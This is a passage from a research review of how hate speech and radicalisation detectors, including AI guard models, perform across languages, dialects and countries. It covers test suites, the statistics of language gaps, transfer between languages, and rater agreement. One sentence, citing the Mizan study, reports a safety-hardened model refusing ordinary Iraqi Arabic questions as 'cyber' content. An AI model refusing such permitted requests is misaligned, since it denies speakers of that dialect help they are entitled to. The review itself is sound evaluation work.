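Whether the errors are mostly missed hate or false alarms also depends on the system. In 2022, Röttger and colleagues trained a classifier on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested it on all ten new suites. It caught 85% of the implicit hate in Hindi, where the large Qwen3Guard caught 23%. But it also flagged 60% of the positive Hindi sentences about groups such as women or Muslims, and nine in ten of the Arabic sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. No simple rule, such as lowering the threshold for Arabic, would therefore correct every system.

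Dialect and script may explain much of the problem. The Arabic suite is in Egyptian Arabic and the Hindi suite is in Latin letters, and this study did not test the same models on Modern Standard Arabic or on Hindi in its own script. PolyGuard was trained on both languages, but Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *PolyGuard* that machine translation supplied 1.47 million of its 1.91 million training examples. Translation software usually produces standard Arabic and Devanagari Hindi, which is not how many people write online. PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were also designed to judge chatbot requests and replies, not social media posts, so the suites test them outside their intended use.

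Software can handle Egyptian Arabic as well as Modern Standard Arabic. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ArabicDialectSafety*, collected 24,051 safe and unsafe prompts in six varieties of Arabic, trained a model on most of them and tested it on the rest. The model, which had already learned from about a billion Arabic tweets, had an F1 score of 0.96 in both Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic, and 0.85 in Moroccan. F1 combines precision with the share of relevant cases found and has a maximum of 1. Dialect can also trigger false alarms in the newest systems. In *Mizan* (2026), one safety-hardened model refused ordinary Iraqi Arabic questions as "cyber" content but refused nothing in Modern Standard Arabic.

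The high scores in *ArabicDialectSafety* call for caution because a program can often get the right answer by recognising the topic. In three of the seven categories (fraud, bullying and hate speech), every prompt is unsafe. A much simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of words and letter sequences, reached 0.93 overall, against 0.95 for the best model. Contrast cases are meant to stop programs from relying on topic alone.

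Developers' published results can look reassuring for a similar reason. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that the large Qwen3Guard has an F1 on RTP-LX of 91.6 out of 100 in English and 88.1 in Arabic, a gap of 3.5 points. On implicit hate, the same model's miss rate was 55 points higher in Arabic than in English. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the model recognises many toxic Arabic words and phrases but not much of what Egyptian speakers imply.

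### How large a gap chance alone produces

A ranking of languages always puts one last, even if a system serves them all equally well. Suppose a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test it on 100 cases in each. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten measurements are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The expected gap between the best and worst languages is therefore 9.2 points, which Sabadin and colleagues also found by simulation. With 400 cases per language, it is still 4.6 points.

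The bootstrap, a common way to put a margin of error on such a gap, draws new samples from the data many times and recalculates the gap each time. It doesn't work here because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so sampling noise pushes the estimate upwards. In the simulations, intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time when that gap was 10 points, and never when it was zero.

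The researchers instead shuffled the results among the languages 5,000 times and recorded the gap each time, to show how large a gap to expect if language made no difference. They moved all the sentences from one template together, because a system that misreads a template when it refers to Muslims will probably also misread it when it refers to women. Each language had only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would have been if the sentences were independent.

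Most of the gaps between languages in missed hate are larger than expected by chance. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, it was 54.9 points, against 20.1 expected. The word list's gap in false alarms was 52.7 points, against 8.5 expected.

One of the paper's main claims, that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic more than other languages, is only partly supported. PolyGuard clearly missed more hate in Arabic than in the nine languages other than Hindi. Its false positive rate was also highest in Arabic (69.0%), but the gap between its highest and lowest rates was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 12.6. PolyGuard often flags harmless Arabic sentences, but there is no good evidence that it flags them more often than harmless German ones.

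Some gaps between languages are probably real even when the samples are small. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard's verdicts on chatbot replies matched human labels in 100% of cases in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Each language had only 50 cases. If Qwen Guard's error rate in all four languages were equal to their average, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest scores, so the 30-point gap between Korean and Swahili is probably mostly real. However, the human judges read Korean translations of the replies, so translation errors could account for some of the disagreement.

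Studies need far more cases to detect smaller differences. If the normal error rate is 10%, a study needs about 200 independent cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language where the error rate is 10 points higher than in the others. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language.

The standard that the researchers set for the systems is also flawed. They compared each system with individual native speakers in each language, and the systems fell reliably short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French. French annotators had labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases hateful, which lowered their own balanced accuracy to 0.70. The guard models therefore had a lower standard to meet in French and did not do unusually well there. The English standard of 0.99 is too high because that suite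 excludes the sentences on which annotators disagreed.

### Changing only the name of the group

The cases in *Multilingual HateCheck* are adaptations, not translations, so part of any gap in a model's results between languages may come from the experts' wording rather than from how the model treats each language. Within one language, researchers can test the effect of the target group by changing only the group named in a sentence. They can't isolate the effect of language this way, because changing the language also changes the words.

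In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used 421 English templates from HateCheck that exist in identical form for all seven target groups. They asked four current language models from Chinese companies to label each sentence and give a short reason. On the full English suite, all four models achieved balanced accuracies of 0.95 to 0.97. MiniMax misjudged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, whereas Perspective judged only 27 correctly in 2020. However, the suite has been public for years, so the models may have been trained on it.

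The models wrongly flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than others, mainly because they misclassified in-group language, not because of the group's name. GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of this gap came from reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups and which accounted for eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people. When Wang and Song counted only templates that existed for every group, GLM's false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points above the average for the others, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 7.8.

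The gaps in missed hate persisted on identical templates. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. It also made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

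A model can therefore agree with human labels more than 95% of the time and still apply a different standard to one group. An analyst who used Hy4 to compare extremist forums might underestimate the hostility of incel forums, where women are the main target. The result also makes comparisons of false alarms between languages less reliable if the suites contain different kinds of sentence. It explains less about the misses in Arabic and Hindi, which are several times larger than any gap between groups in this study.

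### Four languages of Southeast Asia

None of the eleven languages is short of digital text by world standards, so the study probably understates the problem for smaller languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations of 655 English templates, and native speakers edited them. This procedure builds on *SGHateCheck* (2024), a test suite for the languages of Singapore. Three native speakers then reviewed each of about 16,400 sentences, and the 13,579 that passed became the main test.

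The best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, reached an F1 (out of 100) of 89.0 in Indonesian, 87.6 in Vietnamese, 82.6 in Tagalog and 80.2 in Thai. Pangea, the weakest model in Tagalog, scored 53.8 in that language and 73.9 in Vietnamese. Its developers had not included Tagalog in its multilingual training. Ng and colleagues name Tagalog as the hardest language in their summary. In their introduction they also describe Vietnamese as a weak one, but their own results contradict this, since ten of the twelve models scored best in Vietnamese. Which language is hardest depends partly on the model. Tagalog was the worst of the four languages for eight models, and Thai was the worst for the other four, which had the highest overall scores.

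The kinds of error were more consistent than the ranking. Most models recognised threats, slurs and hateful profanity. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it, and also struggled with sentences that negate a hateful statement. The classifier that Röttger and colleagues trained in 2022 had the same two weaknesses in all ten of its languages.

Ng and colleagues also had a language model write longer and more colloquial sentences. On these, o3's score fell to 81.5 in Indonesian and 74.8 in Tagalog. Some of that drop may come from faulty sentences, because only 61% of a sample of the Tagalog ones met the team's quality standard. The main test's translators preferred sentences in a single language, but many Filipinos mix Tagalog and English online, so a model could score well on that test and still misread much of what they write.

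## Systems built in one language and used in another

An agency that has no detection system for a language has to use one built for another. This is called transfer, a term that also covers using a system in a country or community other than its original one. The agency can translate a word list, translate the posts into a language that already has a list or model, or train a multilingual model on labelled posts in one language and run it in another. Most tests of these methods measure hate speech or broad psychological categories, so they provide only indirect evidence about detecting radicalisation.

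### Translating the word list

HurtLex, the list that scored little better than chance in the eleven-language test, began as an Italian word list. The linguist Tullio De Mauro compiled more than 1,000 "words to hurt" for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and sorted them into 17 categories, such as ethnic slurs, animals and crime. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti describe looking up each word's senses in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network, and labelling them by hand. *Finocchio* can mean fennel, a metro station in Rome or, as an insult, a gay man. They discarded irrelevant senses, such as the station, and used a program to find words for the remaining senses in 53 languages.

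The result has two versions. The conservative one contains only translations of offensive senses. The inclusive one adds senses that become insulting through metaphor, so it can include the word for fennel in languages where nobody uses that word as an insult. Choosing the senses was hard even in Italian. Two experts choosing among three labels agreed on 87.6% of a sample, but after the team split the middle label in two, two other experts agreed on only 61%.

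The manual check came before the translation, so it could not catch words whose translations are harmless. The method also misses insults with no Italian equivalent. Some entries were poor evidence even in Italian. In about 6,000 tweets on immigration and minorities, Bassignana and colleagues found that *terrorism*, *thief* and *stealing* were much rarer in the more hateful or aggressive tweets.

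HurtLex did better as one input to a trained classifier, which can learn to ignore bad entries. A team that used it this way came first in both English and Spanish in the main task of a 2018 competition to identify misogynous tweets.

Psychologists have translated the dictionary of LIWC, a word-counting program, into more than ten languages. When they run the English dictionary and a translated one on the same texts, each in its own language, the scores usually correlate strongly, but the averages for many categories differ by medium to large amounts. Even when the correlation is high, a detection threshold set in one language may not work in another. If three texts scored 1%, 2% and 3% for anger in English and 2%, 4% and 6% in Dutch, the correlation would be perfect, but a threshold of 3.5% would flag two of the Dutch versions and none of the English ones.

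Some of the differences come from vocabulary. *Blue* can mean sad in English but not in Spanish or Romanian, so it belongs among the negative emotion words only in the English dictionary. One remedy is to measure how far each text lies above or below the average for its own language. This makes the versions more comparable, but it also removes any real difference between the languages. Someone would always rank highest on such scores, as in SIRA's forum rankings.

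### Translating the posts

Translating the posts into English avoids the need for a second dictionary. Ye and Boot, in *Machine Translation as an Alternative to Language-Specific Dictionaries for LIWC*, compared this approach with translating the dictionary, using Dutch, German and Spanish subtitles of TED talks. They provisionally found that the English dictionary works better on machine-translated text than the translated dictionaries do on the originals. *Word-level machine translation for bag-of-words text analysis* reports that even translating word by word works well enough for sentiment analysis and dictionary counts in eleven source languages, which makes sense because these methods mostly ignore word order.

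These results probably don't extend to extremist forums, because TED talks are polished speeches with little slang or abuse. The word-level study also scores its translations by their similarity to those of professional translators or better software, which doesn't measure whether a detector would find hate in any of them.

A correct translation can remove the word a detector is built to match. *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings* (2021) matches words across languages by the contexts in which they occur. In a general-purpose model, the closest English match for the Italian *migranti* is *migrants*. In a model built for hate speech, the closest English match is *illegals*, and the closest Spanish match is *palestinos* (Palestinians). A good translator would write "migrants", and an English list that relied on *illegals* would not match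 it.

### Training in one language and testing in another

The third route starts with a language model trained on unlabelled text in many languages. Such models tend to represent words with similar uses in similar ways, whatever the language. Developers then train the model further on labelled posts in one language, such as English, and run it on posts in another, such as Italian. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer because the training data includes no labelled examples in the second language.

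Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested how well models trained to detect hate speech in one language detect it in another. The tests covered hate speech against women and immigrants in English, Italian and Spanish. The main model, mBERT, was pretrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Nozza scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts. On a test set that is half hateful, labelling every post the same way would score 0.33.

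On Italian tweets about women, a misogyny-detection model trained on Italian scored 0.81, while one trained on English scored 0.45 and one trained on Spanish scored 0.34. Swearing explained much of the gap. The Italian phrase *porca puttana* is literally an insult to women, but Italians use it as a general exclamation. It appeared in 276 of the 1,000 test tweets, none of them misogynous, and a model trained on English and Spanish labelled all 276 as misogynous. Spanish speakers use *puta* in a similar way. A model transferred to Spanish correctly labelled 58% of the Spanish tweets containing the word, compared with 82% for a model trained on Spanish.

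The explanation fits Italian better than Spanish. When Nozza removed these expressions from the data, the score for transfer from English to Italian rose from 0.45 to 0.66, but the score from Italian to Spanish rose only from 0.46 to 0.48. The problem would also arise less often in ordinary posts than in the test, where the expressions occurred in 29% of the Italian tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, partly because researchers had collected the tweets by keyword. A model trained on Italian could get more than a quarter of the Italian test right just by learning that one phrase was harmless.

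Adding just 25 Italian tweets, 1% of the Italian training data, to the English and Spanish data raised the score on Italian from 0.44 to 0.66.

Transfer looked more successful for hate against immigrants. On Spanish tweets, a model trained on English scored 0.63 and one trained on Italian scored 0.67, compared with 0.63 for a model trained on Spanish. Later work largely overturned this result. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, cut every collection to 2,591 posts, made new training and test sets, and averaged five runs. The table gives the average macro-F1, out of 100, for models tested in their training language and in the other two.

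| Model | Women, same language | Women, other languages | Immigrants, same language | Immigrants, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 80.1 | 46.7 | 76.6 | 58.0 |
| XLM-R, a larger model | 81.1 | 54.9 | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| XLM-T, which is XLM-R with extra training on tweets | 83.1 | 61.4 | 79.8 | 62.8 |

Better models reduced the loss in detecting hate against women from 33 points to 22, perhaps because tweets contain far more everyday swearing than Wikipedia does. The loss for hate against immigrants was smaller but still large, and it fell only from 19 points to 17. When Montariol and colleagues ran XLM-R on the HateCheck sentences, transfer lowered scores most on slurs, by about 15 points for models trained on hate against immigrants and 17 for those trained on misogyny.

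Training XLM-R to recognise sentiment in all three languages at the same time raised its transfer scores by 1.4 points for immigrants but lowered them by 3.9 for women. Training on a language's positive and negative expressions therefore did not make up for the lack of training on how its speakers use insults.

Other studies report better results. In *Cross-lingual Capsule Network for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Jiang and Zubiaga (2021) gave a model extra information about hate-related words, and it beat earlier systems at detecting misogyny in all six pairings of the same three languages. *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Content Filtering* (Pelicon, Shekhar and colleagues, 2021) reports an "impressive ability" to generalise from English, although models trained on the target language still did better. The gap has probably narrowed since then for large European languages, judging by the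 results of the large Qwen3Guard model in the eleven-language test.

### Failures within one language

In Nozza's tests on tweets about immigrants, a model trained and tested on English scored only 0.37, one of the lowest results. Models trained on Italian and Spanish scored 0.64 and 0.60 on the same English tweets. Researchers had collected the English tweets partly by searching for hashtags such as #SendThemBack, and the English-trained model relied too heavily on these hashtags, which did not appear in the Italian and Spanish training data. When Montariol and colleagues pooled the English tweets and split them at random into training and test sets, the same type of model scored 0.73, so the original split apparently mattered more than the language.

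Bullying detectors also fail when moved between datasets in the same language. *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection* (Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2021) reports that classifiers trained on several public collections of messages generally did not work well on collections from other sources. It also reports that most of the collections are small and do not capture the social dynamics of bullying. A classifier trained on single messages learns which insults are common on one site, but it has no information about repetition or an imbalance of power. Such a system could therefore work poorly in a school even if the pupils spoke the language of the training data.

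### Ordinary posts

Researchers search for hateful posts by keyword because random samples contain so few. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead had people label 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022. The sample contains 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

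The study ranks the tweets by score and measures performance by average precision, which averages the precision over successive cut-off points. A perfect ranking gets 100% and a random one gets roughly the base rate. Across all the models, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Much of this fall comes from the rarity of hateful posts rather than from any change in the models' ability to recognise them. About two-thirds of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 67% there. A system that flags 80% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones would have a precision of 88% on existing English datasets, where 31% of posts are hateful, but only 10% if 0.7% of posts were hateful. The 9.4% figure is therefore a realistic guide to a detector's performance in use, but it does not measure how much performance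 falls in transfer.

The same caution applies to comparisons between languages. Tonneau and colleagues report that the best models averaged 23.1% in five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. French (37.7%) and Spanish (34.1%) account for most of that difference. English, which has the most training data, scored 10.1%, about the same as Arabic (10.2%) and slightly below Indonesian (11.1%).

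The results also varied between countries that share a language. The best available model scored 42.9% on tweets from India, 30.9% on those from Nigeria, 12.3% on those from the United States and 9.1% on those from Kenya. However, 1.7% of the Indian tweets were hateful, compared with 0.2% of the Kenyan ones. The model scored about 25 times as high as a random ranking would in India, and roughly 50 times as high in Kenya. The Kenyan score is very uncertain because the sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

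The study's explanation is that models do best where research datasets cover the groups that people actually attack. Political hate, for example, made up 66% of German hate speech but is rare in research datasets. Performance correlated with how well the datasets matched the actual targets (0.76), but not significantly with the amount of labelled data. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 12 samples and some overlap. Models also confused hate with other offensive language, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

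### The same test with different training data

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of transfer because it compares versions of the same model, trained on different datasets, on the same random sample of 30,000 Nigerian tweets. Only 0.16% of these tweets were hateful, so a random ranking would score about 0.2%. The table gives the results for XLM-T.

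| Training data | Average precision on random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|
| American posts | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about a protest movement and the 2023 election | 1.9% |
| Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 3.3% |
| Nigerian tweets about many groups | 22.5% |

The rarity of hate cannot explain these differences, because the test tweets are the same throughout. The American-trained version had scored 84.2% on American posts. One of its mistakes was giving very high hate scores to a common Hausa greeting that contains a word spelled like an American slur for Jews. But two versions trained on Nigerian tweets did almost as badly. Training on data about Fulani herdsmen, for example, did little to improve the model's recognition of misogyny. Nigerian training data was not enough unless it also covered the relevant targets of hate.

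The random sample also shows how much hate a word list misses, which is rarely measured directly. To find training examples, the researchers had chosen 89 words associated with hate in Nigeria and 45 names for communities that Nigerians often attack. Of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample, 94% contained none of these words. The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 83% and 98%, and the researchers designed the list to collect examples, not to detect hate. Still, the result suggests that even a list made for one country can miss most of the hate there.

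Datasets built by keyword search hide this problem. The list would have missed only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the set that the researchers selected with it, because the rest contained a listed word. The researchers therefore also built a training set by repeatedly labelling tweets that a model had scored as likely to be hateful. In this set, 72.5% of the hateful tweets contained no listed word, and models trained on it did better on the random sample than models trained on the keyword set.

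### Fifteen African languages

For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. They gathered keywords from native speakers and, in some languages, from the followers of social media influencers. Even so, most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot study were neutral, because the meaning of some keywords depends on the region. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A system therefore cannot determine the word's meaning from the tweet's language or country alone.

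The best model, trained on all 15 languages together, had an average macro-F1 of 78 out of 100. Its scores ranged from 63 in Algerian Arabic to 91 in Swahili. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released in 2024, averaged about 62 when prompted with instructions alone and 71 when the prompt also included 20 labelled examples. Newer models may do better.

These results also give some support to transfer between languages. Training on all the languages together raised the average score by about two points compared with training on each separately. The team had found only 150 hateful tweets in Yoruba. A model trained on Yoruba alone had an F1 of 7 for hate speech, while the jointly trained model reached 12 and GPT-4o with 20 examples reached 53. When local data is this scarce, a model trained mostly on other languages can do better than one trained only on the local language.

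The scores do not measure how well any of these systems would do on ordinary posts. In eight of the languages, annotators first picked out tweets that looked hateful or abusive, which made harmful tweets far more common in the data than on the platform. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models built on the data to remove posts automatically.

### Radicalisation in Dhivehi

Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, has nearly 400,000 native speakers. The thesis *Detection of online radicalisation in the Maldivian language, Dhivehi* reports that the language had no known tools or datasets for detecting radicalisation. Ibrahim, Ibrahim and Johnstone (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning to Detect Online Radicalisation*, therefore built a detector from local material. Three experts, from academia, the religious sector and the security services, reviewed 200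 texts that a Maldivian intelligence officer had labelled as radical. By majority, they judged 162 radical and 38 not. The team then added posts on everyday topics from X, formerly Twitter, to bring the number of non-radical texts up to 162.

The best classifier found 93% of the radical texts, with a precision of 85%. Because the data was balanced, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 16%. If one post in 1,000 were radical, only about one flag in 170 would be correct.

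The task was also easier than a real search would be. About three-quarters of the non-radical texts were everyday posts, so the classifier could often succeed by recognising the topic. The 38 texts that the experts had rejected would make a much better test, because an intelligence officer had mistaken them for radical ones. The study does not give separate results for them.

The experts also helped compile a list of radical words and phrases. Adding a count of these raised the classifier's F2 score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding radical texts, from 86.9% to 91.5%, but made some other classifiers worse. The experts had picked out terms while reading the dataset, including texts the researchers later used for testing, so the improvement is probably exaggerated.

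A dataset's labels, like its words, can be specific to one country. Ibrahim and colleagues use the Maldivian government's definition of radicalisation, which covers violent advocacy but also "blatant disrespect" for the spirit of the constitution, the law and social norms. A detector trained on a perfect translation of their dataset would still apply that definition in countries with different laws and norms. Their detector also covers only part of what Maldivians read. The researchers discarded 61 of the 257 images in the intelligence archive because the text was in English, although the country's counter-terrorism centre has found that extremists use English to reach younger Maldivians.

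## How people in different countries judge the same words

The Maldivian detector was trained on Maldivian experts' judgements of what is radical. A detector meant for several countries needs training labels that are valid in all of them, which is possible only if people there judge posts alike. Researchers have tested whether they do by asking people in different countries to judge the same posts. Most of these studies cover hate speech or offensiveness. The main work on radical content is COUNTER, Riabi and colleagues' dataset of English, French and Arabic posts.

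### What agreement between raters measures

In a typical study, several people label each post and the researchers treat the label with the most votes as correct. To get kappa, they correct the raters' agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 20% of posts hateful. If they chose at random, they would both say "hateful" 4% of the time and both say "harmless" 64% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of posts. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Krippendorff's alpha, which some of the studies use instead, can be read in roughly the same way. Neither statistic measures whether the raters are right.

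A panel's majority vote also depends partly on who happens to be on it. If 60% of a country's people find a post hateful, a random panel of five will vote "hateful" 68% of the time, and two such panels will reach different verdicts 43% of the time. Five panels from that country would all agree on only about 15% of such posts.

### The same English posts in five countries

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. Their dataset, CREHate, takes 980 posts from an older collection that mostly reflects North America, and 600 from Reddit and YouTube discussions in the four countries outside North America. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided the country's label.

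Judgments from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Judgments from any two countries differed on an average of 21.2% of the posts, ranging from 16.3% for Australia and Britain to 26.0% for Singapore and South Africa.

Culture cannot explain all of this disagreement, because randomly mixed groups of five raters also disagreed on about 19% of the posts. Comparing against mixed groups understates the effect of nationality, since those groups contain national differences too. Two panels from the same country would be a better baseline, but each post had too few raters to form them. The closest substitute is probably the 16.3% disagreement between Australia and Britain. On that basis, about ten of the 26 percentage points of disagreement between Singapore and South Africa reflect a difference between the two countries' raters.

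The study's design probably increased the disagreement. A third of the 600 new posts were ones that two local raters had already disagreed on. Participants were also told to judge from their own cultural perspective and to imagine how others of their nationality would react.

Lee and colleagues report that raters from culturally more distant countries agreed less (the correlation between distance and agreement was −0.66). But the four most distant pairs of countries all include Singapore, and of those four, the least distant pair, Singapore and South Africa, agreed least. The correlation therefore shows little more than a difference between Singapore's raters and the rest. Lee and colleagues also recruited Singapore's raters through a different company, which could account for part of that difference.

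Local slang caused some of the disagreements. Panels in four countries labelled a remark containing *pikey*, a British slur for Travellers, as hateful, but the Australian panel did not. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled a post with a slang abbreviation for Aboriginal Australians as hateful, while the American and Singaporean panels did not. Familiarity with the group being discussed did not always make raters stricter. The Australian and British panels labelled a complaint about the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays as hateful, but the panel in Singapore, where Malays are a minority, did not.

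Slang caused less of the disagreement than ambiguity or subjectivity. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, mostly sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong feelings about a divisive topic or about swearing. They attributed the remaining 18% to slang, missing context and careless labelling. These figures are rough, because the researchers inferred the reasons from the posts without asking the raters. Still, they suggest a limit to what local word lists can achieve, because a developer can add a missing slur but can't add an entry that settles whether a sarcastic remark is hateful.

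Language models of the time also matched some countries' labels better than others. GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Asking it whether a post was hateful in Singapore slightly lowered its match with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%.

### More countries and more languages

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive 4,554 English comments were. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between regions. Region mattered, but even people from the same region hardly agreed with one another. Agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher, because the researchers chose half of the comments as likely to divide people.

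Other studies also find large differences within countries. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues gave their finding as the title of their 2018 paper, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Agreement between raters (kappa) averaged 0.47 across languages, ranging from 0.36 to 0.65, and 0.57 across English-speaking countries.

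Regions in D3CODE grouped in unexpected ways. Raters in Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania judged one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while those in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the regions around India and China did not. Some of these splits are probably due to chance, since there were as few as three raters per region. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation. This disagreement could make extremism harder to detect, because extremist posts often mention these too.

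Many of the D3CODE raters were reading a second language, which could affect their judgement. *The emotional force of swearwords and taboo words* (Dewaele, 2004) surveyed 1,039 multilingual people and found that such words feel strongest in a person's first language. *Cunt* (Dewaele, 2018) found that foreign users of English were less sure than native speakers of what that word means exactly, and tended to underestimate how offensive it is. Yet D3CODE raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. A language barrier should produce the opposite pattern, unless people reading a second language are less likely to notice or admit that they have missed something.

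*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) largely avoided the problem of people judging text in a second language. It translated the captions of 300 memes so that native speakers in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China could judge them in their own languages. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes. Pairs of countries agreed on 74% on average, compared with 79% for randomly mixed groups, and the United States and India agreed on only 67%. The American panel called 51% of the memes hateful, and the Chinese panel 63%. Countries therefore still differed when everyone read their first language.

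Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the American and Indian panels had disagreed about certain memes. The seven attributed 84.6% of the disagreement to culture, such as attitudes to minorities or knowledge of local history, and only 5.2% to language errors. The share for culture is probably too high, because mixed groups also disagreed on 21% of the memes, compared with 33% for the American and Indian panels. The seven people therefore probably gave cultural reasons for many disagreements that chance could have produced.

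### Radical content in English, French and Arabic

COUNTER contains 2,650 posts each in English and French and 2,499 in Arabic, from social media, Telegram and forums. A contractor with expertise in radicalisation collected the posts by keyword and labelled them using fixed guidelines. Each post has a radicalisation level and one of five "call for action" levels, which indicate how strongly it urges people to act.

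Two trained linguists then relabelled 2,624 of the French posts and 921 of the English ones. They were deliberately left free to use their own judgement. They also labelled 300 posts that a language model had written in the voices of fictional people. The table gives the kappas.

| Raters and posts | Radicalisation level, French | Radicalisation level, English | Call for action, French | Call for action, English |
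|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and both linguists, real posts | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| The two linguists, real posts | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| The two linguists, synthetic posts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The English figures may be low because the linguists' native language is French, although they agreed almost as well on the English synthetic posts as on the French ones. The real English posts were probably harder to grade, because their far cruder tone may make it difficult to tell abuse from a call to violence. The linguists' native language could still be part of the explanation, because the synthetic posts sometimes relied on stereotypical keywords and probably contained fewer of the in-group references that a foreign reader would miss.

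The two linguists also disagreed with each other. On "call for action" in French, one linguist agreed more with the contractor (0.63) than with the other linguist (0.42). The linguists differ in age, religion and ethnicity, but comparing two people cannot show whether any of these caused the disagreement.

Nobody relabelled the Arabic posts, so COUNTER cannot show how much Arabic speakers agree about radical content. The posts mix Modern Standard Arabic with several dialects. According to *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024), a sentence's level of dialectness helps predict how well raters who speak different dialects will agree about it.

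These disagreements have a large effect on a model's apparent accuracy. Riabi and colleagues trained a French classifier on the contractor's labels for "call for action". It scored a macro-F1 of 65.7 out of 100 over the five levels when they tested it against the contractor's labels, but 50.3 on the same posts when they used labels combined from all three raters. They combined the labels with MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely label. A model trained on the combined labels scored 57.9 against them and 53.2 against the contractor's. A published accuracy score for radical content therefore partly measures how well the model has learned the habits of particular raters.

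Riabi and colleagues also trained models on all three languages at once. One version used a single classification layer, the final step, which turns the model's internal representation of a post into a label, and another used a separate layer for each language. Separate layers raised the score from 60.9 to 68.8 in French, from 64.0 to 66.7 in English and from 56.9 to 59.5 in Arabic. Only the French improvement is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

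A separate layer lets a model treat the same crude wording as ordinary in English and alarming in French, so the result gives some support to local thresholds. It does not show that language makes them necessary, because the English and French posts mostly come from the far right and the Arabic ones from jihadists, and the contractor may have applied the scale differently in each language.

The synthetic posts were also used to check whether the model treated writers from different backgrounds differently. In French, the share of posts it rated as containing no call for action varied by 60 percentage points between occupations but by only 17 between genders. This comparison is unreliable because there were eight occupation categories, some of them very small, and small groups produce large gaps by chance.

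### Whether better instructions would help

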